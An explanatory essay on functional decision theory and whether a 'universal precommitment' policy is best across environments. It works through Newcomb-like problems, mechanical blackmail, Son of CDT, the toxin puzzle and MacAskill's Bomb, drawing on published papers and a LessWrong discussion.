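# Universal precommitment in functional decision theory: can one policy of commitment be best across all environments?

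## Background: decision theories, predictors and precommitment

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result from its choice. In most everyday problems, the agent's circumstances do not depend on what it chooses. Packing an umbrella, for example, does not affect whether it rains. But in some problems, a person or machine predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, and decision theorists have disagreed about these for more than fifty years. One example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a ride into the city if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can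 detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, where dollars stand for utility, a measure of how good or bad the agent judges an outcome to be. The question is whether the agent should pay once it reaches the city.

At the cash machine the agent has nothing left to gain by paying, but an agent that will pay does better on average than one that will not, measured from the desert onwards. Suppose the driver judges honest and dishonest passengers correctly 99% of the time. An agent that will pay gets the ride 99% of the time and loses $1,000. The other 1% of the time the driver misjudges it and it dies, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. Its average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. An agent that will not pay is left to die 99% of the time and rides free the other 1%, so its average loss is $990,000. At these stakes, the agent that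 will pay does better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

These averages are *expected utilities*, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Each is the expected utility of a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent could make ("on finding myself in the city, pay"). The *environment* is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and what it gets, including the desert, the cash machine and the driver. The driver is also a *predictor*, part of the environment that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. The probabilities come from the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it gives to environments before the observations in question, in this case before it knows whether this driver will predict its action correctly. Once in the city, the agent knows that it got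 the ride, and much of the argument about the case is about whether it should still care about the sums it did in the desert.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under all the decision theories discussed here, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ over which probabilities the agent should use when it imagines taking an act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that gives the best expectation once one conditions on having chosen it. In effect the agent asks which act would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as their equation (2):

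EDT(P, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the agent's probability distribution over how things might be, x is what the agent has observed, and a is an act in A, the set of acts open to the agent. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expectation under P. The vertical bar means "given that", and "argmax" gives the act with the largest expectation.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Equation (3) is

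CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

G is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operator "do", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, sets the act to a, recalculates everything downstream of the act in the graph, and leaves everything else unchanged. If an act and a past event are correlated only because they share a cause, the evidential agent takes the correlation into account, while the causal agent ignores it.

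In the city, both kinds of agent keep the $1,000. The causal agent keeps it because paying would bring no benefit. The evidential agent is already sure that it is safe, so learning that it had paid would only be bad news. If they know themselves well enough to foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves both in the desert.

### Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in a problem that Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left B empty if she expected it to take both.

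An evidential agent calculates the expected payoff of each act conditional on taking it. Given that it takes one box, B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000 (the paper misprints this as $999,000). Given that it takes both, B is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is $11,000, and the agent therefore takes one box. A causal agent reasons that its act cannot change what is in B. If p is the probability that B is full, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent usually gets $1,000.

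Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and sides with CDT. He points out that with these sums, EDT favours one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal thinks ordinary statistical patterns in human behaviour could make such a predictor possible, and that taking both boxes is plainly rational once one pictures the case this concretely. He argues that near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If one holds that such a simulation would be conscious, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and then even CDT favours one box.

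Part of the trouble is that the two sides disagree about what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Yudkowsky and Soares informally define it as the utility one would expect an agent to attain, on average, if it faced the problem repeatedly. This is enough to score an agent in Newcomb's problem, but it does not specify how to score one across many different problems, and they concede that they would prefer to have a general-purpose metric.

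### Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their alternative with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design and no signal passes between them, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of what the other shows. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function, meaning that both would have behaved differently if the function had given a different output. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe copying down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still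 have been pink if someone had bought a green one for Paris.

On this view an agent's way of deciding is also a function, from beliefs, goals and observations to acts. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of this function, so her forecast depends on its output much as the second display depends on the sum. She need not decide things the way the agent does. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains, the agent's decision function is an input to hers. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, develop the same theory for philosophers. In one of their cases, which shows the limit of the idea, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. They argue that a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on how the agent reasons.

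Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing the output of one's decision function that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output, predictions included. Equation (4) is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The graph G now shows logical and mathematical dependences as well as causal ones. The quotation marks (underlining in the paper) mark the variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of its own decision procedure on the inputs P, G and x. Levinstein and Soares's slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," means that the agent sets this variable where a causal agent would set its physical act.

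A less obvious change, which matters more for what follows, is that FDT does not condition on the observation x. In equations (2) and (3), x is to the right of the bar, so the agent takes it as given. In equation (4), x appears only in the name of the variable. When the observation changes from x to y, an FDT agent sets its output on y instead of its output on x, without discarding the scenarios in which it would have seen something else.

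This second change makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If the agent imagines its procedure returning "one box", B is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. For "two boxes" the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but this agent considers only what depends on its decision and ignores correlations like the one in the pink-calculator example.

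An agent can use Equation (4) only if it already has the right graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding one. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. A function's output is necessary, so asking what would have followed from a different output means reasoning from an impossibility, and they admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, considers the problem less serious, though he is a causal decision theorist. Most people do not know which function describes their decision-making. For them "my procedure recommends one box" is an ordinary claim that could be true or false, since they might have had a different procedure. The difficulty returns for an agent that is certain of its own algorithm, as an artificial agent with access to its source code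 might be. Kocurek thinks it can be solved there too, but does not settle on a solution. In the hitchhiker and in Newcomb's problem, the description of the case already specifies what depends on what, so the lack of a general method does no harm, but it might in environments where the dependencies are less clear.

### Transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. The agent then sees that both are full.

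When evidential and causal agents see that box B is full, they treat its contents as fixed, compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for B alone, and take both. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will rarely fill box B for them. An FDT agent takes only box B, even though it can see the $1,000 in the other box.

The reason is easiest to see with whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares in fact prefer a version of FDT in which the agent picks the best policy and then looks up the act for whatever it has observed. They set this version aside in their paper because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in problems with several agents. With transparent boxes there are just four policies, and a predictor of 99% accuracy gives them these expectations:

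| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

The agent adopts the first row, sees a full box, and does what the row prescribes. Such a choice is *updateless*, meaning that it is based on the agent's expectations from before the observation rather than after it.

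Yudkowsky and Soares say that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. Subtracting $1,001,000 from the first and third rows gives exactly the hitchhiker averages, -$10,990 for the agent that pays the driver and -$990,000 for the one that does not. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes therefore needs a reason other than the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer the two problems differently because of the framing, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral.

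Critics of FDT can accept every figure in the table and still reject the inference from "agents like this end up richer" to "this act is rational". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both transparent boxes is the rational choice, while granting that nearly everyone who takes one ends up with $1 million and most who take both leave with $1,000. Kocurek also finds FDT's verdict highly counterintuitive, since the one-boxer leaves behind money they could have taken.

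### Binding oneself in advance

A *precommitment* is a step taken before a choice that fixes how one will later choose. The hitchhiker might sign an enforceable contract, or give the driver something worth more than the fare to hold until they reach the cash machine. CDT and EDT agents would both want to do this in the desert. A step that made payment certain, and that the driver could read as accurately as she reads anything else, would raise their expectation from -$990,000 to -$10,990, so they should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. Both would also bind themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice of the transparent boxes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because seeing a full box leads it to take both.

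Precommitment helps only if a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and the agent commits before the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares retell a thought experiment in which someone offers a causal agent two binding commitments. The first is to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and it takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction. The second is to give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a love of cigarettes. The agent eagerly accepts the first offer because the predictor responds to what the agent is going to do, so committing makes a full box far more likely. The agent turns down the second because its choice has no effect on the lesion, so quitting would take away a pleasure without changing its chance of cancer.

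An FDT agent pays the driver without needing a contract or a blindfold, because paying is what it would have bound itself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents do better than CDT and EDT agents in problems they call fair, roughly those in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. The policy of acting in every problem as one would have precommitted to act, whether or not one did, amounts to a *universal precommitment*. Does this policy benefit an agent in all the environments it might face, or only in problems like these, which its advocates chose to show its advantages?

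## What universal precommitment is, and how it differs from committing case by case

The phrase "universal precommitment" comes from an argument on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have worked on theories like FDT. The argument took place under *Found Paper*, a short post by the user the gears to ascension on 27 November 2023, which linked to Noah Topper's paper *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. The commenter jacob_cannell, who was defending EDT, understood FDT to mean always honouring the precommitments that one's past self would have made if that past self had known what one knows now. They called this a universal precommitment, and thought it would be rather complex to work out whether adopting it is beneficial.

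In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied reaches nearly the same idea while trying to make FDT easier to accept. Schmied starts with a blackmail threat that everyone agrees it would be good to have committed to resisting, then generalises to the "great commitment", which is a single commitment, made now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied invites readers to make it on a count of three, then tells them that they have become FDT agents for all practical purposes. Schmied prefers a different framing, according to a footnote.

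The two statements differ on whether the agent must actually have committed. Schmied's version includes a single, very open-ended commitment made at a definite time. On jacob_cannell's description, it is enough that the past self would have committed, even if it never did. Someone who reaches the hitchhiker's cash machine without ever having thought about these problems should pay if hypothetical commitments count, but they have made no actual commitment of the kind Schmied describes. FDT fits the hypothetical version, since no term in equation (4) represents what the agent has promised.

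### Mechanical blackmail

Blackmail is a harder test of the policy than the hitchhiker, because the agent may have to accept a large loss to avoid a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares take their main example from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then sends the blackmail letter automatically.

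CDT and EDT agents pay when they get the letter, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she targets them. An FDT agent refuses, because it compares the two outputs its decision function could give on receiving the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program, and the agent loses nothing.

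Now suppose that she sometimes makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects payment from an agent that would refuse, and assume that she never overlooks one that would pay. Then

expected loss from refusing = e × $1,000,000

expected loss from paying = $1,000

and refusing is cheaper whenever e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.0009, or 0.09%, which makes the expected loss from refusing $900. Among 10,000 agents that would refuse, nine get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in all. Among 10,000 agents that would pay, every one gets the letter, and together they lose $10 million. Each of the nine unlucky refusers knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that $1,000 would stop the program. Under FDT it still refuses.

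Yudkowsky and Soares then say that the agent pays if the chance of error is instead 0.011%. This looks like a typo for 0.11%. Refusing would cost an average of $110 at 0.011%, giving the agent even more reason to refuse, but $1,100 at 0.11%, which would make paying cheaper.

As the break-even point shows, the policy depends on how accurate the blackmailer is, so it is not a blanket rule against giving in to threats. If she were right 99% of the time, like the driver in the desert, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and an FDT agent would pay her. Refusing blackmail requires a very good predictor because it risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. The hitchhiker's policy risks $1,000 to save $1,000,000, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough. Tapatakt, another commenter in the LessWrong thread, similarly says that FDT agents in general decide what to do given the rules of the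 situation, rather than resolving never to do a certain thing.

### Is the great commitment a tautology?

Schmied says the great commitment is tautologically good, because it is only a commitment to "the actions that would have been good to have precommitted to". Schmied admits that the meaning of "good" is not yet clear but treats it as a detail to work out later, although the agent's choice in the blackmail problem depends entirely on it.

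An agent needs probabilities to judge a commitment's expected value, and the great commitment does not supply any. Suppose one agent's prior puts the blackmailer's error rate at 0.05%, so it expects refusing to cost $500 and would have committed to refusing. Another agent's prior puts the rate at 0.2%, so it expects refusing to cost $2,000 and would have committed to paying. Both can keep the great commitment and still respond to the same letter in opposite ways. The wording also does not specify whether an agent that has learned the true rate since making the commitment should use the new figure or the old one.

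The condition in jacob_cannell's definition, that the past self has one's present knowledge, would settle that question, but taken literally it gives the past self too much information. The past self would know that the letter was going to arrive, so it would compare $1,000 with $1,000,000 and commit to paying, as an EDT agent does with the letter in hand. To match FDT, the past self may know the rules of the problem, including the blackmailer's error rate, but not that the letter will come. The moment of evaluation therefore matters as much as the prior. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing is the better commitment before the letter arrives and the worse one afterwards.

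The agent also needs a way of imagining what would follow from each commitment. Schmied accepts this, and separates how an agent imagines alternatives, on which CDT and EDT disagree, from whether it is updateless. The great commitment settles only the second. In the smoking case, an evidential agent of the simple kind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would think it good to have committed to giving up smoking, and a causal agent would not. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes the standard behind FDT as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. This description applies the standard to patterns rather than single acts, but does not specify the prior or the moment.

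Once the agent has all of these, the commitment with the highest expected utility is trivially the best one by that standard. The same would be true of a standard that favours paying the blackmailer. But it is not trivial that an agent would gain by making the great commitment today, because that depends on whether its present expectations agree with the standard it will later use to decide what "would have been good", and it may have hardly any expectations about problems it has never imagined. One reader of Schmied's post wondered whether they had just committed themselves to always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, where two players get nothing unless they agree on how to split the money. That commitment might be good, as long as the other player had not made the same one.

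### Binding, resolving and rewriting oneself

The uncontroversial cases of precommitment involve a device that takes the later choice away. Schwarz calls this "binding", a term he takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. If you bind yourself to one-boxing, you turn your future self into an automaton that is sure to one-box. He says nobody disputes that you should do this if you can do it before the prediction. An agent with a universal precommitment has no such device. It could wire the blackmailer her $1,000, but it refuses because it works out that it would have bound itself to refuse. Someone can therefore approve of binding in every foreseen case and still reject the universal policy, because only the universal policy applies to an agent that still has a choice.

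A resolution also leaves the choice open. Schmied compares the great commitment to telling yourself at night that you will get up early, which makes you more likely to do it even if you don't feel like it in the morning. Under McClennen's philosophical theory of resolutions, "resolute choice", it is rational to carry out a plan even when doing so has become locally harmful. A resolute agent would refuse the blackmailer if it had planned to. If it had never thought about blackmail, it would have no plan to carry out, whereas the universal policy would still apply.

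jacob_cannell thinks that this extension is a mistake, and that it is obviously suboptimal to bind yourself retroactively to a precommitment you never made. The great commitment partly avoids the objection because the agent has in fact resolved something, even if the resolution never mentioned blackmail. But the agent has to be able to form a resolution that broad and keep it. Schmied thinks people can do this, though whether anyone could keep it when their life was at stake, as in a problem known as Bomb, is an empirical question. One reader found that part of their brain began trying to make the commitment as they read the invitation, while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through.

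Self-modification changes the rule by which an agent decides. A CDT agent that wants to refuse reliably must either rewrite itself or find a binding device, whereas an FDT agent uses the same rule before and after the letter arrives. As JBlack puts it in the thread, FDT does not require precommitment to be an available action, because the right act already follows from the theory and the agent's state of knowledge. In reply to similar claims, jacob_cannell argues that any real implementation of FDT would have to use self-modification or binding somewhere, and counts even remembering something as modifying one's memory. By this definition, every agent that learns is modifying itself, so the definition cannot distinguish FDT agents from EDT agents. The objection does apply to agents that start with another decision theory, because they need a way to acquire the universal policy and will use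 their existing theory to choose what to acquire.

### Son of CDT

CDT agents would not choose the universal policy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Forum writers call the resulting agent "Son of CDT".

A CDT agent values a change in itself only for what the change will cause. Suppose that on Tuesday such an agent considers becoming a one-boxer. If a predictor is going to examine it on Wednesday, the change is worth making because she will examine the new version. But if she examined it on Monday and has already filled the boxes, nothing the agent does on Tuesday can affect their contents, and becoming a one-boxer would only lose it the $1,000 in box A. The agent therefore adopts a rule of one-boxing for predictors who examine it after Tuesday's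 change and two-boxing for those who examined it before. An agent that had followed FDT all along would one-box for both.

This gap may hardly matter for people. Schmied argues that nobody was predicting their behaviour precisely enough before their great commitment to make a difference. An FDT agent would ignore a forecast based on someone's age or manner, as it does one based on eye colour, so predictors of that kind do not create the gap. The argument is convincing for ordinary people, but less so for an agent whose reasoning others could examine in detail before it made any commitment.

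For a CDT agent, it is too late to commit once the prediction has been made. An EDT agent choosing a policy for its future self can still have a reason to include a predictor who has already made her prediction. If the agent becomes a one-boxer on Tuesday, this is evidence that Monday's predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent loses that reason once it has seen what is in box B or received the blackmailer's letter. Under FDT, it is not too late to commit even after the agent has observed the result.

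Yudkowsky and Soares also use Son of CDT as an argument against CDT. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT does not. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT doesn't endorse itself and hold that being inconsistent over time is rational. An FDT agent holding the blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT even for a moment. It reasons that an algorithm that arranged to pay in this way would be a tempting target and would get more letters. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT endorses its own use in fair problems.

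### What a standing policy could save

Yudkowsky and Soares call relying on a separate precommitment for every problem "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". An agent that commits case by case has to anticipate each problem in some detail. If it bound itself to refuse all blackmail and then met a blackmailer who wrongly expected 1% of refusers to pay, the commitment would have raised its expected loss from $1,000 to $10,000. An agent with a universal policy can wait until it knows the details of a problem before working out what it would have committed to.

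Binding also costs money. Let q be the probability that the agent will ever meet a blackmailer of this kind. A device that ensures refusal is then worth

q × ($1,000 − e × $1,000,000)

to a CDT or EDT agent that can get it in time. If q is 1% and e is 0.09%, the device is worth $1. Even if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, it is worth only $10. A sensible agent would not hire a lawyer for that, so it stays unbound, and if the blackmailer does turn up, it pays her. There may be thousands of such problems, each too unlikely to be worth a contract, and the agent could well meet one of them. A universal policy covers them all without a fee for each.

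A contract has an advantage over a policy because other people can read it. If the blackmailer cannot tell agents that would refuse from agents that would pay, she may threaten both, and then refusing costs the full $1,000,000. An FDT agent that knew this would pay, because her forecast would not depend on its choice. It would also have the same reason as anyone else to sign a contract that she could see. The policy replaces binding devices only when predictors can accurately judge how the agent will decide.

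Universal precommitment may also save an agent from paying to avoid information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. An EDT agent facing two transparent boxes does expect this, and would therefore pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows that the agent will wear one, the agent's expected payoff rises from $11,000 to $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to look. A CDT agent would gain nothing from the blindfold, because it takes both boxes whether or not it can see them.

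An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance gains nothing from the blindfold either. It can do anything with its eyes open that it could do blindfolded, by acting the same way regardless of what it sees. Seeing the boxes only gives it more policies to choose from. Here the extra options are worth $10, because the agent can take both boxes on the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves B empty. This holds as long as nobody punishes the agent merely for looking.

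Yudkowsky and Soares think the arguments from precommitment and from information get their force from the fact that FDT agents end up with more utility, and they do not present these savings as independent arguments for FDT. They say they would plausibly endorse binding or blindfolding oneself if doing so were important for getting more utility.

### Can an EDT agent do as well by binding itself?

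According to jacob_cannell, the usual comparisons are unfair because they let only the FDT agent make an earlier move. In the desert, an EDT agent that can commit itself binds itself to pay the driver. In the city, if it has not committed itself, it keeps the $1,000, which is the best act available at that point. On this view, one should compare decision theories only in exactly the same environment with the same options, and FDT then has no advantage on any particular problem over an EDT agent that can precommit for that problem.

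Commenters in the thread test this on a case that one of them, Heighn, considers perhaps the clearest counterexample to EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner will not pay. The letter explains all this. Paying does nothing about termites, but an EDT agent that gets the letter pays because, given the letter, paying means the house has none. If p is the probability of termites, before any letter arrives an owner who would refuse expects to lose p × $1,000,000, and an owner who would pay expects to lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more. jacob_cannell agrees that an EDT agent would precommit to refusing if it could do so before the letter arrived, but insists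 that paying is right once the letter has come. So FDT has no advantage even in this case if the EDT agent has advance notice and a way to bind itself.

The claim holds for mechanical blackmail too, if binding is free. The table gives expected losses, calculated before the blackmailer makes her prediction, when her error rate is 0.09%. The fee for a binding device is c.

| The agent's position | EDT agent | Agent with a universal precommitment |
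|---|---|---|
| Foresees the blackmail and can bind itself, with c below $100 | $900 + c | $900 |
| Foresees the blackmail but has no device | $1,000 | $900 |
| Does not foresee the blackmail | $1,000 | $900 |

If c is zero, the agents in the first row do equally well. The universal policy can therefore help, apart from saving the fee, only when the agent has no binding device or does not see the problem coming. Tapatakt describes the same two situations in a reply to jacob_cannell, using a different problem in which a box holds either $1 or $100.

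jacob_cannell doubts that an agent able to follow FDT could ever be without a device, since following FDT would itself involve self-modification or binding. They also point out that people in the hitchhiker's position agree to pay and precommit to it without much trouble. But the hitchhiker has no enforceable contract in the desert, and what makes them pay is only that they are the sort of person who keeps such agreements. If having that disposition counts as using a device, then an agent that is disposed to pay has a device by definition, and the claim that EDT with binding does as well as FDT loses most of its content. As for problems that the agent does not foresee, jacob_cannell replies that an FDT agent wins them only by losing in other environments that were more likely. No single example can settle whether that is true.

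An EDT agent that bound itself once to the universal policy would not have to foresee each problem. quetzal_rainbow argues in the thread that any agent with a reasonably good model of the world would see that FDT agents do better and would turn itself into one. jacob_cannell agrees that a powerful EDT agent would adopt the universal precommitment if it believed that doing so was best across the universes it might be in. Tapatakt thinks this more or less concedes the argument, because an agent that is able and willing to make such a commitment, in a way that predictors can recognise, has roughly become an FDT agent. Tapatakt also finds it strange to call EDT better if the best an EDT agent can do is behave like an FDT agent. jacob_cannell mostly accepts this, but calls EDT "dominant" in the sense that an EDT agent can become an FDT agent, whereas an FDT agent cannot go back without breaking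 its commitment.

Universal precommitment does not dominate committing case by case in the usual sense, which would mean doing at least as well in every environment and better in some. The freedom to switch later helps an agent that first needs to find out whether the policy is beneficial, and an agent that has the policy from the start lacks that freedom. But an agent that waits may get the blackmailer's letter before it has switched, and by its own standards it is then too late to commit to refusing. Having the policy from the start avoids this risk.

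Tapatakt's "roughly" is also needed. An EDT agent chooses the policy with the best expectation given that it adopts it, so even though it is updateless afterwards, it has chosen its policy by evidential reasoning. If people who adopt a policy of not smoking are less likely to have the lesion, an EDT agent has a reason to adopt that policy, while an FDT agent has none. An EDT agent that bound itself early enough would act like an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and both blackmail cases, but it might act differently where a correlation does not come from a prediction. Schmied thinks that combining EDT with the great commitment "just works", but jacob_cannell points out that an EDT agent's ability to adopt the universal policy does not show that adopting it is optimal.

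## Whether a good commitment makes the later act rational

Suppose that an agent would have done well to bind itself to paying the driver in the desert. It never did so, it is now in the city, and it pays her anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think that paying is rational, and one of their reasons is an argument from precommitment. Applied to the transparent boxes, it goes like this:

1. It is rational to precommit to taking only box B.
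2. If it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had.

So taking only box B is rational, even for an agent that made no commitment and can see the $1,000 it is leaving behind.

Almost everyone grants the first premise when the agent knows about the problem before the prediction, though Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that it extends to problems nobody has warned the agent about. Most of the dispute is over the second premise, which is not a logical truth because something can be worth bringing about without being reasonable to do.

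### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit called this possibility "rational irrationality". On his view, it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act in a certain way even though the acts that follow are irrational. Suppose the hitchhiker has a pill that will make him hand $1,000 to the driver in a daze when they reach the city. He should take the pill because it will save his life, but that doesn't show that giving away money in a daze is a good way to make decisions. If changing one's character is like taking the pill, the second premise is false.

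The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same distinction but dislikes the phrase because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational. He thinks the disposition is rational and the act is not. He proposes a "global" version of CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might assess. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Someone whose character other people can read may do best to become a cooperator. According to global CDT, they should become one, but cooperating is still the wrong act each time.

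MacAskill thinks FDT's defenders confuse a standard for judging acts with a procedure for producing them. In chess, success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. If FDT is a proposal about which procedure to run, the wealth of FDT agents is relevant to it, but CDT and EDT are proposals about which acts are right, so that wealth does not refute them.

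### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, separates the commitment from the act more sharply. *Rationality and Success* (Greene, 2013) quotes a version in which an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by tomorrow afternoon the money is yours whether or not you drink, and drinking would only cause you a day of pain.

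Greene defends something close to the second premise and denies that the puzzle counts against it. The billionaire pays for an intention, whatever you do afterwards, so the most profitable plan is to intend at midnight to drink, then drop the intention once the money arrives. An agent that always picks the best act available at the time can follow this plan as well as anyone. Binding yourself to drink might not earn the money because, as the philosopher Edward McClennen pointed out, a device that ensures you will drink does not ensure that you intend to. Greene then alters the puzzle so that the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that you will drink. In this version, people who would drink usually get the million and the others usually don't, which makes it a Newcomb problem.

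Greene's answer works only if you can form an intention that you expect to abandon. If you cannot sincerely intend to drink while expecting not to, your prediction of tomorrow's choice determines whether you have the intention tonight, and the two versions are much the same.

Greene gives an example of an agent that acts as its own predictor. A reluctant runner promises herself three laps of the park instead of the usual four. The promise gets her out of the house only if she believes it. After three laps, a fourth will probably seem like the best thing to do, and if she foresees running it, she stays at home and gets no exercise, so she does better if she is someone who would stop at three.

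### Bomb

MacAskill's own counterexample, Bomb, challenges the second premise far more strongly. You must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

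MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left and burns. He thinks this violates a principle that should constrain any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows for certain what state the world is in, and what each act would yield, should take the act that yields the most. Here the agent could avoid death by paying $100.

Whether an agent would have committed to Left depends on how bad it thinks burning is. Let B be the loss from burning and C the loss from paying $100, both in units of utility, and assume that the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Then, before the prediction,

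expected loss from a policy of taking Left = 10⁻²⁴ × B

expected loss from a policy of taking Right = (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × C

Taking the bomb is therefore best in advance only if burning is less than about 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. If every dollar matters equally, that threshold equals a loss of $10²⁶. An agent for whom burning is worse than that, or worse than losing any sum of money, would have committed to Right, so it is consistent with FDT for that agent to take Right.

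Few people could honestly claim to be such an agent. Anyone who would drive across town to save $100 accepts a far larger chance of dying in a burning car. Some people may resist Left because they disbelieve the stated error rate, and a commenter on the critique suggests that you are more probably misinformed about the predictor. If you had thought there was one chance in a billion that she was a fraud who puts a bomb in every Left box, the threshold would fall to about $100 billion, and many more people would have committed to Right. But that changes the example, and with MacAskill's numbers most people would have done well to commit to Left, even though most would be horrified to follow through.

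Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, defends Left in comments on the critique. He compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Demski judges a choice by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, and he thinks a problem must specify how agents come to face it. In Bomb, agents that would take Left almost never see a bomb.

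The comparison defends the first premise well but the second less well, because the gambler has no further choice to make, while the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 to walk away. Demski could answer that the bet consists entirely of this choice, since an agent that would walk away on seeing a bomb never placed the bet, and the predictor will almost certainly have charged that agent $100. This answer is correct about the odds, but it gives no reason why the odds should still guide someone who has already seen the result.

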